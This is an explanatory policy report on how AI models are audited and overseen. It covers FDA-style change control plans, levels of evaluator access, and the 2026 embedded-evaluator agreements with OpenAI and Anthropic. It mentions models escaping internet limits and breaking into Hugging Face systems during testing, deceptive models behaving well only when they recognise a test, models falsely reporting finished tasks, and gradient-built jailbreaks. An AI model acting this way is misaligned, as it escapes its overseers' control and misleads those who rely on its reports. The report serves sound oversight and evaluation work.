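The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of regulating software that changes. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

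Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans and raises no more false alarms than the last. The company could immediately release a version that finds 96% and meets the limit on false alarms, but not one that finds 94%. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use outside the plan, so the company would have to go back to the FDA.

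An AI provider could write a similar plan for its filters. Before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it could have used such a plan to set the highest acceptable success rate for misuse attempts and the tests to measure it. Anthropic could then have released the change as soon as the new filter passed. A regulator would have known what the filter had to achieve and could have asked for the results.

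The comparison is limited in important ways because the FDA can keep a device off the market until the agency is satisfied, whereas none of the three state laws requires approval before release. The Code requires a provider to send the AI Office a report, but not to wait for the Office's consent. A company has less reason to negotiate a plan in advance if it can make the changes without one.

A medical device also has a stated purpose, so the FDA and the manufacturer can agree on what counts as working properly. People use a chatbot for everything from homework to medical advice, and no fixed set of prompts covers all of that. A plan for a particular safeguard, such as a biology filter, is more realistic than a plan for a whole model.

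The manufacturer normally tests each new version itself. The FDA can inspect the manufacturer's records, but the plan does not prove which version a hospital is running. The same doubt would apply to an AI provider on a larger scale, because it can change its servers for every customer at once.

These plans also cover only changes a company intends to make. A plan would not have stopped Anthropic's router from sending requests to the wrong servers in August 2025. The person who edited Grok's prompt without permission ignored xAI's review process and could have ignored a plan as easily.

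## Evaluators inside the companies: the 2026 agreements

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand the access an employee has, but it gives independent researchers no such right. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give a few of them inside access by agreement. These embedded evaluators can find out exactly which version of a model they are testing and which filters and instructions the company uses with it. But the company still decides what they may see and can keep some of what they learn out of their reports.

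### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are not enough for a rigorous audit, and describe three kinds of access that go further.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Use the probabilities to guide attacks |
| White-box | The weights, the activations (numbers the model computes as it reads a text), the gradients (which show how a small change would affect the output) and the ability to fine-tune | Build stronger attacks and search for hidden abilities |
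| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results | Aim tests better and trace a problem to its source |

A model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so a black-box tester can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but cannot prove that none exists. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely instead of guessing. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts that researchers had worked out this way on open models. Fine-tuning can show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training.

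Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a model tells liberal and conservative users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can only compare the model's answers. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be adapting its answers to them. This is better evidence than a set of similar answers, but the classifier could also fail because it is weak, and they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

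*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same system the public uses, and API testers often don't. Even so, black-box access is necessary, because an auditor who studies only the weights learns nothing about the filters and routing. An evaluator inside the company therefore still needs to test the finished product.

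### Three levels for dangerous-capability tests

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

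| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, raw reasoning, copies saved during training, a version without safety training, and filters that the evaluator can switch off | The system prompt, the model's tools and a description of its safeguards | Finds obvious dangers and separates a refusal from a lack of ability |
| AL2 | Also logprobs, sampling settings, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Also the provider's test methods and default settings | Reduces random variation and gives a better estimate of the model's limits |
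| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and the complete filters | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | Gives the best chance of finding hidden abilities, and lets evaluators check the provider's own results |

The evaluators get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. AL1, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, offers far more than an API customer gets. For example, the independent testers of Claude Fable 5 could not switch off its filters.

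Logprobs make a test more repeatable as well as more accurate. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and gives the right option a probability of 70%. A tester who sees only the answer will record a success on some attempts and a failure on others, but logprobs show the 70% directly. This removes nearly all of *W*, the variance between answers to the same question, from the earlier formula for the standard error. For a single score on 200 questions, the standard error in the earlier example falls from 3.2 points to 2.6. In a comparison on the same questions, where *B* cancels out, almost no random error remains. The benefit is smaller when a model reasons at length before it answers, because the final probability depends on randomly sampled reasoning.

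Charnock and colleagues also write that independent replication requires continued access to a model after the provider has replaced it, but none of their three access levels includes this. An evaluator with AL3 access in March could therefore be unable to repeat a test in June if the provider has replaced the model in the meantime.

Evaluators have often had much less time than the proposed minimum. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had a week or less. But during a longer test, the provider may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators didn't test. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, received an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, according to the system card quoted in a forum post by Ivanov.

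Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its outside testers confirmed that GPT-5.5's launch configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test that final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's account of it.

### Why testing the final version may be too late

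During internal testing, OpenAI's models got round limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers were still investigating the incident in the summer of 2026. No test of a released model could have prevented it, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the case to argue that outsiders need to be present during development.

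Apollo gives three reasons. First, a company may use a dangerous model internally long before it sells access to it. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, which evaluators can't check by sending prompts through an API. Third, models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains that a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well for the evaluator and differently afterwards.

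These are good reasons to give evaluators inside access, but they may still learn little from it. Five days before Apollo's post, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Apollo Research largely shares this concern, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Readers would then at least know what a finding is evidence for.

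Two visits earlier in the year had very different results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They lacked some of the most important evidence because they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

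### From the September promises to the November agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe this as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

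OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company presented them as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord. He finds this claim plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What its staff can see | Duration and reporting |
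|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and some staff | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
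| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets the priorities within the run, and a separate test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

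Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its financial terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests some independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings would still want to know about the offer.

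The access falls well short of an employee's, as Transluce itself acknowledges. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

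Employees' conversations can help evaluators establish which system a test result applies to. An evaluator with every model file might still miss an unapproved edit like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa. Employees might well have mentioned that edit in a message the same day.

OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies instead grant evaluators' requests by default, and refuse only when they have a specific reason and tell the evaluators what it is. They also recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. OpenAI's agreements are still pilots, though Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

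### Who controls publication

OpenAI can limit what the evaluators publish, as their announcements confirm. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce says OpenAI can "request" these redactions but not impose them, yet it expects that they could prevent it from showing all its evidence. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

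Transluce's agreement also forbids it to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee receives those results in full, but the public report will cover only released models. Outsiders have no other way to test the internal models, which were a large part of Apollo's reason for wanting evaluators inside the companies.

According to a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Apollo's terms let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. (OpenAI calls this an attestation, but it is a statement by the company and does not involve secure hardware.) A company could refuse to confirm an embarrassing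 fact, leaving the evaluator to find documents that prove it.

Both groups are allowed to tell the public when restrictions have affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the deal. Transluce has promised to list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Even without seeing the records, readers can then tell whether a finding of no deception is based on all of them or, say, only a third.

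These terms are freer than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. An evaluator that relies on a company's cooperation can still criticise it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

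OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, one of the principles it set out in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is standard practice for security holes and protects users. But the flaw may be gone from the public service by the time the report appears. If so, outsiders won't be able to reproduce the finding, even if it was correct. The report would need to say when the company made the fix, and ideally the evaluator would test the system before and after it.

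### Findings that outsiders could check

Anyone with an account can repeat an API test, though the system may have changed since the original test. An embedded evaluator can identify exactly which system was tested, but nobody outside the company can repeat the work. The evaluator could partly solve this problem by publishing a small part of the assessment in a form that others can run.

Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a released model falsely reports having finished a task in 12% of 2,000 runs. The report could include the following:

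| What to publish | What readers could check | Likely objection, and a way round it |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot's API identifier, the effort level and other settings, and the system prompt and filters in use | Whether the finding applies to the version they use | The prompt may be secret, but the company could publish a cryptographic commitment to it |
| Transcripts chosen at random, with the grades | Whether the grading is sensible | Some may be dangerous or confidential, but the report could say how many the company removed |
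| A set of test tasks, with the result of every attempt | Whether the public service behaves the same way | The company could train on them, so the evaluator could keep a second set private |

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol already covers part of the first row. It states that METR tested both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version and could see the model's raw reasoning.

At a failure rate of 12%, five transcripts, the minimum for company reports under the EU's Code of Practice, would include at least one failure slightly less than half the time, while 25 would do so 96% of the time. The transcripts have to be chosen at random, because otherwise either side could pick examples that suit it.

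For the public test, the evaluator might choose 200 tasks that often produce the false reports. Before leaving the company, the evaluator would run them twice on the same day, once on the internal copy of the model and once through an ordinary customer account, a comparison few other people can make. Similar results would be evidence that the company was serving the system the evaluator had examined, at least for this behaviour.

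Outsiders could then repeat the 200 tasks whenever they liked. Suppose the model made false reports on 40 of them during the assessment and on 22 a month later. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in 80. The finding would no longer describe the current service, most likely because the service had changed, since the evaluator had matched the two systems at the start. If the score stayed near 40, the outsiders would have confirmed part of a confidential assessment without seeing any confidential material.

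This works only for behaviour that shows up in a released model. It can't confirm a claim about training or a company's internal monitors, such as METR's assessment of a single training run at OpenAI. The nearest thing to replication there is a second evaluator with the same access. If OpenAI kept the run's checkpoints and transcripts, another group could grade its own random sample of them without knowing METR's results, and see whether it found misbehaviour about as often.
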